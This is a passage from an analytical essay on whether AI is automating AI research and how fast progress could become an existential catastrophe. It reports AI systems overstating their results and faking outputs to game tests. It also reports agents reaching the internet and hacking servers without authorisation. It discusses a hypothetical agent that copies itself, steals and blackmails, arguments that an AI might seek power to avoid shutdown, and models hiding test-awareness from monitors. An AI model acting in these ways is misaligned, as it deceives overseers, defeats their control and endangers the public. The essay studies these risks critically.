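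The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. To meet it, the company must observe or expect progress at that rate, and automation must be a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged from METR's report that the company seemed to have crossed it already. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models.

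### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more, because their work is only one of the things that make models better. Cotra estimates how much more in three steps:

1. Models improve through better software and through more training compute. Suppose each supplied half of the earlier progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If software supplied two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for some of the acceleration having other causes, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
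2. Better software requires both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments doesn't grow any faster, the researchers' speed-up is the square of the speed-up in software, or between four and nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Keeping up the new pace therefore takes more and more help from AI, and Cotra guesses that the speed-up needed by now is about tenfold.

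Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. Cotra describes a tenfold speed-up as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passes for everyone else. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because ten people don't get ten times as much done as one.

Kwa's threefold estimate does not fit. If we reverse the first two steps, a 2.8-fold speed-up among researchers makes software improve √2.8 ≈ 1.7 times as fast, and total progress only about 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. Part of the gap may arise because Kwa used code output from the second quarter of 2026, and Anthropic has had stronger models since then. Extra chips may explain another part.

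Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes the case for chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company also uses compute to test ideas. Researchers who produce ideas faster need more of it, so Anthropic would have had a strong reason to increase both together. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

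If compute for experiments had kept growing at its old rate, doubling the pace of software progress would have required about 3.5 times as much labour, because 3.5^0.55 ≈ 2. If Anthropic increased labour and compute in the same proportion, doubling both would have been enough. Labour would then account for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying that by METR's 80% gives 44%, and Tadepalli likewise concludes that AI's share falls below half.

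On Tadepalli's account, AI still matters to the acceleration because it made the extra chips worth using. But a loop that needs more chips each time it speeds up can run only as fast as the company can obtain them or take them from other work. The software-only explosion that Eth and Davidson modelled would happen without extra chips. The amount of research compute Anthropic has added is therefore one of the most useful facts it could publish.

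### Giving AI a whole research project

A company can greatly speed up its research while people still decide what to investigate. To take over research, AI would also have to make those decisions. According to 董's Chinese news report *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, Chan and colleagues care less about any one benchmark score than about whether AI can link dozens of steps and pursue one research goal for hours or days.

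Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. The researchers who wrote the papers, and so knew the problems thoroughly, then graded the results.

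The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but they made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the authors rejected both papers without hesitation. Kirgis and colleagues chose this design because most tests use narrow tasks that a program can check, and submitting AI-written papers to a conference means relying on overworked reviewers whose verdicts vary a good deal by chance. But two papers are a very small sample, and an author may undervalue an approach that differs from their own.

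Epoch AI used a measured result instead of a human grader. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training method that would improve performance as much as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention that trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Any new method that worked as well would have counted. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, although they ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are little evidence that models can invent one.

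The comparison is harsher on the models than it looks, because researchers publish the methods that work, and many fail for each one that does. A skilled person with the same budget might also have achieved only a small part of the gain, and Epoch's figures do not measure how often people would have done better. Results for one method also can't establish how models would do across the field. Still, a laboratory without human researchers would have to produce such successes regularly, and neither model came close.

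The models also overstated what they had achieved in reports on their own work. A human reader could discover this by checking the experiments, but in a fully automated laboratory, other AIs would have to notice. If they did not, they would build the next round of research on false results, and the loop could slow down or go wrong even though each AI was productive.

These failures are compatible with METR's estimate. At Anthropic, people supply the research questions and AI does more and more of the work of answering them, so progress can double even if AI can't choose a good question. Anthropic writes in its essay *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains much worse at choosing goals. The company thinks this gap is what separates today's AI from a system that could design its own successor.

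It is less clear how long the gap will last. Kirgis and colleagues published in July and Epoch AI in October, and companies have since released stronger models and keep others private. In November, METR found that public models were improving rapidly at the skills AI research requires (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Repeating either test with new questions would give better evidence than another rise in the share of code written by AI.

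### What would show that a recursion had begun

The most direct sign of an intelligence recursion would be AI conceiving, testing and deploying an important improvement to a leading model without human direction. METR found no such case at Anthropic. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon.

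One such discovery would show that AI could do the work, but not that research no longer needed people. To show that, Anthropic's 26% would have to rise close to 100% and include the choice of research questions. People would also have to stop providing the high-level supervision that the current figure allows. But a company might keep supervising as a precaution long after research could proceed without it, so the share of work done by AI could understate what the AI could do.

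Even if AI speeds up AI research, the result might not be an explosion, because the pace of progress could rise once and then hold steady. METR's published estimate compares the average rate before October 2025 with the average rate after it, so it cannot show whether the pace doubled once and then held steady or is still rising. Finding out would take several more generations of models.

Cotra's third step offers indirect evidence of feedback. If discoveries get harder to find, and neither staff nor compute grows any faster than before, AI's contribution must keep growing for the pace of progress to stay doubled. But the public data cover only about a year, and if Tadepalli is right that research compute did grow faster, AI would account for less of the speedup.

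Tom Davidson, whose work with Eth set out the condition that r must exceed 1, separates the two issues. In Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, he writes that METR's findings made him expect full automation considerably sooner, but only moderately raised his estimate of the chance that progress would then keep accelerating. He divides the loop into three links and judges what the findings imply for each:

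| Link in the loop | Davidson's view after METR's assessment |
|---|---|
| Better models do more research work | Much stronger than he had thought |
| More research work speeds up research even if compute lags behind | Stronger, but a shortage of compute could still appear later |
| More research produces better models | A little stronger |

His evidence on the second link is that progress doubled even though, in his view, only labour had grown faster. He thinks this rules out the strictest view of bottlenecks, that extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra compute. That conclusion depends on his assumption about compute. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic also ran many more experiments, the doubling does not show what labour could do alone, so it does not rule out the strict view.

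METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks behind that finding. Chan and colleagues are more cautious about the longer run. Olson (2026) reports in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that they consider an intelligence explosion far from certain, because hard-to-automate work or limits on compute could prevent it.

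None of the signs of a recursion has yet appeared in public evidence. Outsiders might not see them promptly, because they would appear first in internal models and in records of who decided what to try, which companies have commercial reasons to keep secret. The best public measures are also becoming less useful, because as models approach full marks on existing tests, progress could seem to level off even if the loop were still speeding up.

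## How a fast advance could become an existential catastrophe

Hendrycks's fourth and fifth premises are that people may lose control of rapidly improving AI and may never get it back. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. People could come to depend on AI until they can no longer overrule it, somebody could let a capable agent loose, or automated research could advance faster than its safeguards.

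### What makes a catastrophe existential

Extinction and permanent disempowerment are the two existential outcomes described earlier. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds a third, in which some people survive but civilisation collapses beyond recovery.

For an AI disaster to become existential, the AI must have serious effects in the real world, the effects must spread, attempts to stop them must fail, and survivors must be unable to recover. Each step needs its own evidence. If an AI breaks into a power company's computers, for example, that is evidence only about the first step. Permanent disempowerment can also happen without a disaster, because people may gradually hand over authority and then lose every realistic way to reclaim it.

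Sienicki and Sienicki express this as a sum:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

Q is the chance that humanity avoids all three outcomes if the catastrophe happens. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, Q is 95%, and the chance of permanent disempowerment without any catastrophe is 1%. The total existential risk is then 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.01, or 1.5%. Disempowerment without a catastrophe contributes twice as much to this total as a catastrophe does, even though a catastrophe is ten times as likely.

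### Growing dependence on AI

People could gradually lose control to AI, starting with ordinary business decisions. A company that lets AI make decisions works faster than its competitors, so they do the same. AI moves from writing emails to running departments and supply chains. The work becomes too complex for people to follow, so they need more AI to manage it, and they gradually lose the skills to do it themselves. Armed forces face the same pressure, because a country that removed AI from its defences would be weaker than its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that this can happen without anyone seizing power or intending to give it up.

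This route doesn't need a sudden jump, only AI good and cheap enough that anyone who refuses to use it is at a disadvantage. A jump would make the process more dangerous by automating whole industries at once, before workers and governments had time to adapt.

The result would become permanent if switching the systems off meant economic collapse, if nobody still knew how to do the work, and if any country that withdrew alone would lose out to its competitors. But people can depend on a system without losing control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI to the power grid, which people can't shut off without immense harm. People still regulate electricity companies, replace their equipment and dismiss their managers. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argue that people who delegate stay in charge as long as they keep real decision rights, workable alternatives and institutions that can revise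 the arrangement.

The comparison with electricity fails if AI also advises ministers, drafts regulations and inspects other AI systems. People might then keep the legal right to change course without understanding enough to use it. Even so, a later generation might find a way to reverse this that people today can't foresee.

### One capable agent let loose

Somebody could also run a capable agent without safeguards and tell it to survive and spread. People have already tried something similar with ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to cause harm, but it achieved nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a far more capable successor that copies itself to scattered data centres, steals money to pay for computing power, and blackmails or manipulates people who might stop it. It then takes over robots, uses them to release biological weapons, and slowly rebuilds industry under its control.

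An agent like this would need abilities well beyond any demonstrated so far, but those abilities wouldn't have to arrive suddenly. A jump matters mainly because it might leave defenders without any system as strong as the loose agent. If abilities improve gradually, companies and governments will probably have many systems about as strong, and some experience with weaker agents.

Copies in many places would make the agent hard to remove. To keep control permanently, it would also have to manage without the people who run the power stations, make the chips and repair the machines. An agent that killed them too early would eventually stop running. Extinction by this route therefore depends on robots and automated factories as well as intelligence, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe today's humanoid robots as rudimentary.

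Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that AI could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Such a takeover would be a huge disaster, but it would become existential only if people could never disconnect the affected machines and rebuild, or if the AI used its access to do something worse.

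In 2026, agents at OpenAI reached the internet without authorisation. This containment failure is evidence that a developer can misjudge what its agents can do, but not that those agents could have supported themselves outside the company or resisted a serious attempt to stop them.

In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport blames OpenAI's haste to do well on a hacking test. He compares its conduct to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one survives long enough to win a navigation contest. In a second essay, *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people*, he traces the hazard specifically to agents that run for days without supervision, have few limits on what they may do, and keep trying no matter how often they fail. Ordinary coding agents, by contrast, have long lists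 of forbidden commands.

If Newport is right, developers could remove much of the danger by running their agents differently, without making the models weaker. His remedy works for careless developers, but Hendrycks's scenario starts with someone who leaves out the safeguards on purpose.

### A recursion that outruns its safeguards

An intelligence recursion is the route that depends most on speed, because AIs design their successors faster than people can inspect them. If the safeguards miss a flaw, a new generation may have aims that its developers did not intend, and it then helps design the next. By the time anyone notices, the AIs may be too capable to contain. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the gap in ability between such AIs and people to that between an adult and a group of three-year-olds.

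They write that if people start a recursion at full speed, even with the best existing safeguards, losing control is "highly likely and the default". They give three main reasons:

1. **Present safeguards are unreliable.** Training that rewards good outputs may teach a model to hide a bad tendency instead of removing it. Other methods alter the model's internal workings, but they are only moderately dependable. Hendrycks and colleagues think that careful developers can keep reasonable control of today's individual systems. A recursion would begin with those systems and carry forward any faults.
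2. **Nobody can safely test the later stages.** Engineers normally learn from failures, but a failure late in a recursion could be the disaster itself. Testing one AI is also no substitute for testing a large population, just as a group of well-meaning people can produce results that none of them wanted.
3. **Rivals punish delay.** Safeguards use computing power that could otherwise speed up research, and thorough human review would slow the AIs to human speed. A government that fears losing a race may accept a risk it would normally reject.

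Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the last point with the first atomic test. Some Manhattan Project scientists feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that states in an AI race would accept a risk of 10% or more, over 30,000 times as high.

A faster pace also means that more progress happens during each safety check. If research ran ten times as fast as today, a three-month review would span as much progress as 30 months does now. Either the research would have to wait for the review, or the reviewers would end up reporting on a system that was long out of date.

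These are good reasons to think that control would be fragile, but they don't show how likely it is to fail. Suppose a recursion goes through 20 generations. If the safeguards have a 95% chance of holding in each generation, the chance that they hold throughout is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If they have a 99.9% chance each time, it is 98%. Whether loss of control is "highly likely" therefore depends on the chance that safeguards hold in each generation, which nobody has measured. The calculation also treats every failure as final, although people might catch and repair some. And it assumes that safeguards work equally well against stronger AIs, which may be too optimistic.

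Matthew Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, expects it to get easier to extend control to smarter AIs. He argues that judging an action is usually easier than coming up with it, so people could supervise an AI slightly smarter than themselves and train it to behave well. That AI could then help supervise the next one, and this could continue with no obvious limit. If he is right, each generation of AI would bring better safeguards as well as more danger.

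Hendrycks and colleagues also expect AIs to work on safeguards. The disagreement is about whether the chain of supervision would still work at full speed. Barnett's argument is strongest for small steps with results that people can check, such as a mathematical proof. Checking whether a new training method has made a model less honest is much harder. The models in Epoch AI's test of research ability, for example, overstated their results.

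Hendrycks and colleagues object to a fast, competitive recursion, but they do not claim that control is impossible. They end their paper by accepting that a slow recursion, supervised by several countries with a low tolerance for risk, might one day produce a superintelligence that benefits people.

Ordinary progress could eventually complete the automation of research and start a recursion without a sudden jump. That recursion could cause trouble without becoming an explosion. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that smooth progress can also outpace safeguards. They think acceleration can amplify the risk but is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential outcome. The loss would be permanent if the resulting AI were far more capable than people and prevented them from correcting it, which it would need a reason to do.

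### Why an uncontrolled AI might seek power

Hendrycks finds such a reason in structural realism, a theory of how states behave. No world government protects states from one another, and none can be certain what the others intend. A state that wants only to be safe therefore has reason to build up its strength, even if it has no wish to conquer anyone. Hendrycks applies the same reasoning to an AI outside human control:

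1. No higher authority guarantees that the AI will keep running.
2. People or other AIs could shut it down, and it cannot be sure of their intentions.
3. It values its survival.
4. More money, computing power and influence would make its survival more likely.

The AI therefore has reason to gain power. The argument doesn't require the AI to hate people, be conscious or enjoy domination. But it assumes the AI has already escaped control, so it can't explain the escape. It supports the fifth premise, that people might not regain control, better than it supports the fourth.

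The obvious objection to step 3 is that a language model might not resist being switched off. Evolution gave people and other animals a strong drive to survive, but developers train a language model to predict text and complete tasks. The usual reply is that survival is useful for almost any other goal, because an AI that is switched off can't finish its task. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that continued operation and extra resources can help an AI reach its goal. They add that the benefit depends on the goal and the drawbacks, and that a trained system may not act on an incentive that an ideal planner would follow.

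Step 4 is also less certain than it looks. A weak AI that tried to gain power might alarm people and get shut down, so obedience could be its safest course. Its incentive to seek power would grow as it became harder to stop. If AIs would reason this way, good behaviour from weaker systems would be poor evidence of how stronger ones will behave.

Even an AI with conflicting goals might bargain instead of fighting, as rival companies and states usually do. In a related criticism in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Rory Svarc argues that the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne have not substantiated their claim that extremely powerful AIs will enter destructive conflict with humanity. In their reply to critics, Cappelen and his co-authors maintain that AIs will form goals that conflict with human ones. But an AI with such goals would have reason to fight only if it expected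 to gain more by fighting than by making a deal.

### Whether models have values of their own

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika, Hendrycks and others, is Hendrycks's main evidence that models acquire preferences nobody gave them. The researchers asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of lives in different countries. They then looked for a single scale of value that would explain the choices. Their model gives each outcome an average value, μ, and a spread, σ, which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing A over B is

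P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's average value is one unit above B's and both spreads are 1, the model should choose A about 76% of the time. When one set of values predicts nearly all the choices, the preferences are coherent.

The fit improved as models grew larger, according to the summary in *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026). The researchers also calculated exchange rates, such as how many American lives a model treats as equal to one Japanese life. Drawing on this work, Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, which, without correction, preferred the existence of an OpenAI model to the life of a middle-class American.

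Later research confirms that the answers are orderly but casts doubt on whether they predict behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four subjects: religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted values correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of held-back choices, and never less than 88.9%. But the outcomes the models preferred did not work as incentives. A model might therefore rank its own existence highly on a questionnaire and make no effort to preserve it. This remains an inference, because the four subjects did not include self-preservation.

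The preferences may also depend on the job a model is doing. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that changing the deployment context changed which countries a model favoured. The researchers also designed a test with 50 outcomes, including those that matter most for Hendrycks's argument: stopping a shutdown, preventing an edit to the model's values, and being replaced. A will to survive that varied with the context would be a much weaker basis for a long struggle with humanity than a stable one.

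Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, test stability differently, by systematically varying the forced choices. They contrast the view that a model has stable values with the view that it is a mixture of a vast number of possible characters. On the second view, a questionnaire may reveal only the character that its questions brought out.

*Utility Engineering* thus provides good evidence that models answer consistently, but only weak evidence that they have a drive to survive. Critics still can't rule out such a drive in future systems. Developers increasingly train agents to finish long tasks despite obstacles, and an agent could learn to treat a shutdown as another obstacle without ever ranking its own survival highly.

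### What better reasoning may add

A model that reasons well about chemistry may also reason well about its own position. *The Reasoning Trap* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two abilities can't be separated, because the rules of logic are the same for every subject. In its example, a model could notice that the requests in a conversation are becoming more sensitive, as they often do in safety tests, and infer that it is probably being tested. It could then infer that a bad answer may lead developers to change it, because they retrain models that fail tests.

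Sahoo and colleagues define five levels of situational awareness, meaning a model's understanding of what it is and what circumstances it is in:

1. It recognises that it is an AI.
2. It can tell a test from ordinary use.
3. It understands how its developers trained it.
4. It considers how its answers will affect its own future.
5. It predicts its own behaviour and reasons about its limitations.

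They place the leading models firmly at the first level and in the early stages of the second. Awareness of tests would be enough to make a developer's results misleading, because a model that behaves well when it recognises a test may behave differently in use. Training could make this worse. A model that loses reward for writing that it is probably being tested may learn to leave the thought out while still acting on it, and people who inspect its chain of thought would find nothing wrong.

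Sahoo and colleagues argue for all this but do not measure it. Their central step is open to doubt, because a model's skill at using a rule of logic can vary across subjects even if the rule is equally valid in all of them. For example, reasoning training raised mathematics scores far more than it improved models' ability to guess where a photograph was taken. Even their formal result shows only that awareness after an improvement is at least as high as before, so an improvement that is too small may not raise it at all.

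They also propose that gains in three kinds of reasoning multiply. A 10% gain in each would then raise awareness by 1.1³ − 1, or 33.1%, compared with 30% if the gains added up. They offer no measurements for estimating this extra effect, which is small unless the gains are large.

The move from the third level to the fourth has a deeper problem. Sahoo and colleagues include the premise that remaining in use is valuable to the model, which is the same disputed claim about survival and can't be derived from logic alone. Better reasoning could help an AI that already wanted to survive, but would not by itself create that desire.

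Reward hacking doesn't require self-awareness or a will to survive. In the freelance tests, GPT-5.5 faked its images and so looked successful without doing the job. A person eventually checked, so the cheating did little harm.

Greater ability can make such failures worse because a stronger system finds loopholes that a weaker one would miss. Sienicki and Sienicki show when a small error in a measure leads to only a small loss. If the score for every possible course of action is within ε of its true value, the highest-scoring action is at most 2ε worse than the best one. With a maximum error of three points out of 100, that is at most six points. But developers can check the error only on behaviour they have seen. A convincing fake might score 90 when its true value is zero, and a strong system may be the first to find it.

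### What researchers have observed and what they infer

Sienicki and Sienicki separate observed mechanisms from plausible extrapolations, and both from existential outcomes. The table applies their distinction to the three routes.

| Route | Observed | Plausible extrapolation | Existential outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Companies delegate more and more work to AI | AI makes most important economic and military decisions | People can never take those decisions back |
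| Loose agent | OpenAI agents reached the internet without authorisation | An agent copies itself and pays for its own computing power | It defeats every attempt to stop it and no longer needs people |
| Recursion | AI speeds up AI research, and models exploit flaws in tests | Automated research moves faster than people can check it | A superintelligence permanently resists correction |

There is less evidence as you move from left to right. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that critics have no standard argument to answer, and by calling the stories unfalsifiable they also claim that no observation could prove them wrong. They run Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the dispute. One reader replied that it is unfair to accept only empirical evidence, since an argument can be sound before the event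 it predicts happens.

The objection that the argument is unfalsifiable applies mainly to the last column, because nobody can run an experiment on human extinction. Researchers can test much of the middle column, for example by measuring whether an agent can copy itself inside a sealed network, or whether people at a company can still do its work when the AI is off. Repeated failures by increasingly capable agents would count against the second route, while successes would support it without proving the final step.

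### Misuse and war

Franzen worries less about AI killing everyone than about people using AI "to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans". Misuse doesn't require an AI with its own goals or a loss of control. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with a chemical weapon in Tokyo in 1995. They fear that AI could give such a group the expertise to make a biological weapon that spreads by itself.

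A loose agent, like the engineered pandemic discussed earlier, could kill an enormous number of people without causing extinction. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) put the threshold for a catastrophic risk at roughly 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people, and Europe recovered. Grey and Segerie also cite an argument that a collapse without recovery is possible but extremely unlikely. Unlike a disease, however, a hostile AI could deliberately pursue survivors, which gives it a more direct path to extinction.

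Cyberattacks are a less direct route to extinction. Attacks on power and water systems could kill many people, and some damaged equipment takes years to replace. But survivors would still have the knowledge and materials to repair it, so the catastrophe would be existential only if something else prevented them from rebuilding.

War could begin before anyone built a superintelligence. A state that feared a rival's AI project might attack the project while it still could. AI might also weaken nuclear deterrence by helping one side find the other's hidden weapons or defend against them. Few past catastrophes would match a nuclear war in scale, but anyone arguing that it would cause extinction would again have to show why no group could survive and recover.

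Victory might lead more directly to a permanent outcome. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could support a totalitarian regime that nobody could overthrow, and Grey and Segerie count such a regime as existential. Most of humanity would be permanently powerless, even though a few people remained in charge. As with dependence on AI, permanence is hard to establish. Past regimes have fallen to internal disputes and failed successions, and while AI might remove some of those weaknesses, nobody has shown that it would remove all of them.

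### Developers' motives

In the routes described so far, developers want people to stay in control but fail to ensure it because of haste, error or competition. In *Suicidal Compassion* (September 2026), Hendrycks argued that some developers may be willing to give control away. He mainly criticizes utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing, no matter who experiences it. If AIs could be happier than people and exist in far greater numbers, a universe full of them might contain more wellbeing than one that people control.

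He also criticises accelerationists, who see AI as the next stage of evolution. The computer scientist Rich Sutton, for example, has called succession to AI "inevitable". Hendrycks cites estimates by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AIs would be morally superior, and about 5% because AIs would be fitter to survive. Hendrycks cites no survey to support these estimates.

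Hendrycks accepts that the people he names may all oppose or at least not favour extinction, but he worries about what they would do if they had to choose. Suppose the public voted to keep AI's power limited. A utilitarian employee who believed this would prevent a vast amount of future happiness might release an AI capable of overturning the vote. Hendrycks calls this influence an "insider threat" and thinks the government should eventually block it. He would prefer AIs to follow Eigenism, a theory that gives more weight to the wellbeing of those to whom one is more closely connected.

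His essay adds a motive to the second route by suggesting that an idealist inside a leading company could let an agent loose. It gives no example of anyone planning to do so. Having friends, relatives or former colleagues in a utilitarian movement is weak evidence of what an employee would do in such a crisis.

Readers replied in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a discussion on a forum for effective altruism, the movement whose influence Hendrycks criticises. One pointed out that the movement is almost obsessively concerned with preventing extinction. Utilitarians may also doubt that AIs can be happy, or fear that they would suffer. Another replied that an AI with the wrong goals would not maximise anyone's wellbeing, so even someone who wanted happy AIs to inherit the universe would first have to solve the control problem. A third was less sure, since an AI might look after its own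 wellbeing very well and still wipe out humanity.

Critics also argue that Hendrycks rejects impartial concern because he dislikes where it leads, without showing that it is wrong. Impartial concern would have required slave owners to free their slaves, and they would have disliked that too. This is a fair criticism of his philosophy, but it doesn't remove the practical risk, because even a correct moral theory could lead someone to gamble with other people's lives.

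The view that worries Hendrycks has defenders. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the same forum, argues that human extinction would not necessarily destroy all future moral value, because AIs could build a civilisation across many galaxies. Someone could accept this claim about what would be lost and still do everything possible to keep people alive.

Other evidence about motives is mixed. The researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that developers fear a rival will build the technology if they don't and want to make a great deal of money, and that some want AI to replace humanity (openparliament.ca). Alexander (2026) observes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that company leaders warned of extinction before they had companies, which counts against the suspicion that they do so to promote their products. Sincere fear has not stopped them from building the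 systems, however. Competition can push even developers who want humanity to survive into running a recursion too fast, so Hendrycks's wider argument does not depend on anyone welcoming extinction.

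## Timelines and probabilities

Hendrycks's five premises contain no dates. A forecast based on them would have to say when each event will happen and how likely it is. Published forecasts are hard to compare because people use the word "timelines" for different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six events a forecaster might mean, including an AI with particular abilities, AI taking over AI research, a point after which human decisions no longer make a difference, a visible takeover, and everyone's death. A forecaster could expect the first of these in 2027 and still think the last will never happen.

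### Hendrycks's own estimates

In March 2025 Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he put the chance of a catastrophe, or of AI ending "extremely poorly for all of us", at "more like 50-50". His estimate had fallen from about 80% some years earlier, even though he said in the same conversation that AI was developing much faster with reasoning than it had in the previous generation.

He said he had lowered his estimate because there was now more of a strategy. He had just published one with Schmidt and Wang, but it was only weeks old, and he doubted that China had yet thought along those lines. A strategy that no government has adopted is a weak reason to lower the estimate by 30 points. The estimate also has no deadline, and it covers more than existential risk because it includes catastrophes from which people would recover.

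In autumn 2025 Hendrycks said more specifically that AGI would not arrive within a year but could easily arrive this decade, and that a self-sustaining hacking agent was plausible within five years. The year has passed without a published score showing that any model meets his definition of AGI, but in August 2026 the test's website still had no scores for models newer than GPT-5.

The hacking part of Hendrycks's other forecast happened quickly. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models broke into the servers of the start-up Hugging Face and three Anthropic models hacked into three other organisations during testing. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the incidents in July 2026. The forecast as a whole is still unresolved, because people had disabled some of the guardrails and breaking into a server is much easier than continuing to run outside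 the company afterwards. Hendrycks's call in November 2026 for an indefinite pause suggests that he is no less worried than before, but it isn't a probability estimate.

Hendrycks also told Frazier and colleagues that AI might become much more prominent by the middle of 2025, perhaps after a big advance in agents. That advance did not come on time. In August, Greenblatt (2025) calculated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that METR's time horizon was doubling about every 135 days, down from 185 days in 2024. But even much larger training runs had not produced very large jumps, and models had not reached the eight-hour horizon that Greenblatt had thought possible by then. In October, people were talking about an AI bubble.

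Agents took off the following winter. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that coding agents had exploded in usefulness and popularity. By September the debate about human survival was back in the general news. Hendrycks seems to have been right about the cause but several months to a year early. This is only a rough check, since these sources follow AI progress and news events and do not measure public attention.

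### AGI and automated research

In an October 2025 article written with Hiscott, Adam Khoja, who helped write the AGI test, estimated a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% on the test by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A company could have such a model privately for some time before releasing it.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had recently said that AGI was about a decade away. Khoja and Hiscott acknowledge that he may have meant something more demanding by AGI, so the two forecasts could be closer than they seem. Both were made in the month when the faster period that METR measured at Anthropic was just beginning. They are now more than a year old and predate the evidence from 2026.

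The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published enough revisions to its forecasts to show how its members reacted to that evidence. Its best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a scenario in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but its members' medians were later. For example, if a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 17% and 2029 14%, then 2027 is the most likely year, but the median is 2029, when the total passes 50%.

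*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this to about 75%. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

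The biggest change came after METR's assessment of Anthropic. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. The term roughly means that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the member of the group who expected this soonest, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

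The group used several methods to estimate the date.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the results that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each point on a capabilities index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
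| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Most of them use METR's estimate or figures from Anthropic, so a mistake in that evidence would shift several dates at once. The earliest date also comes from a model that had recently forecast poorly. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as the group now thinks it is. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason but reached no firm conclusion. When they also made the model match the smaller speed-up they estimate for May 2026, it gave a later date.

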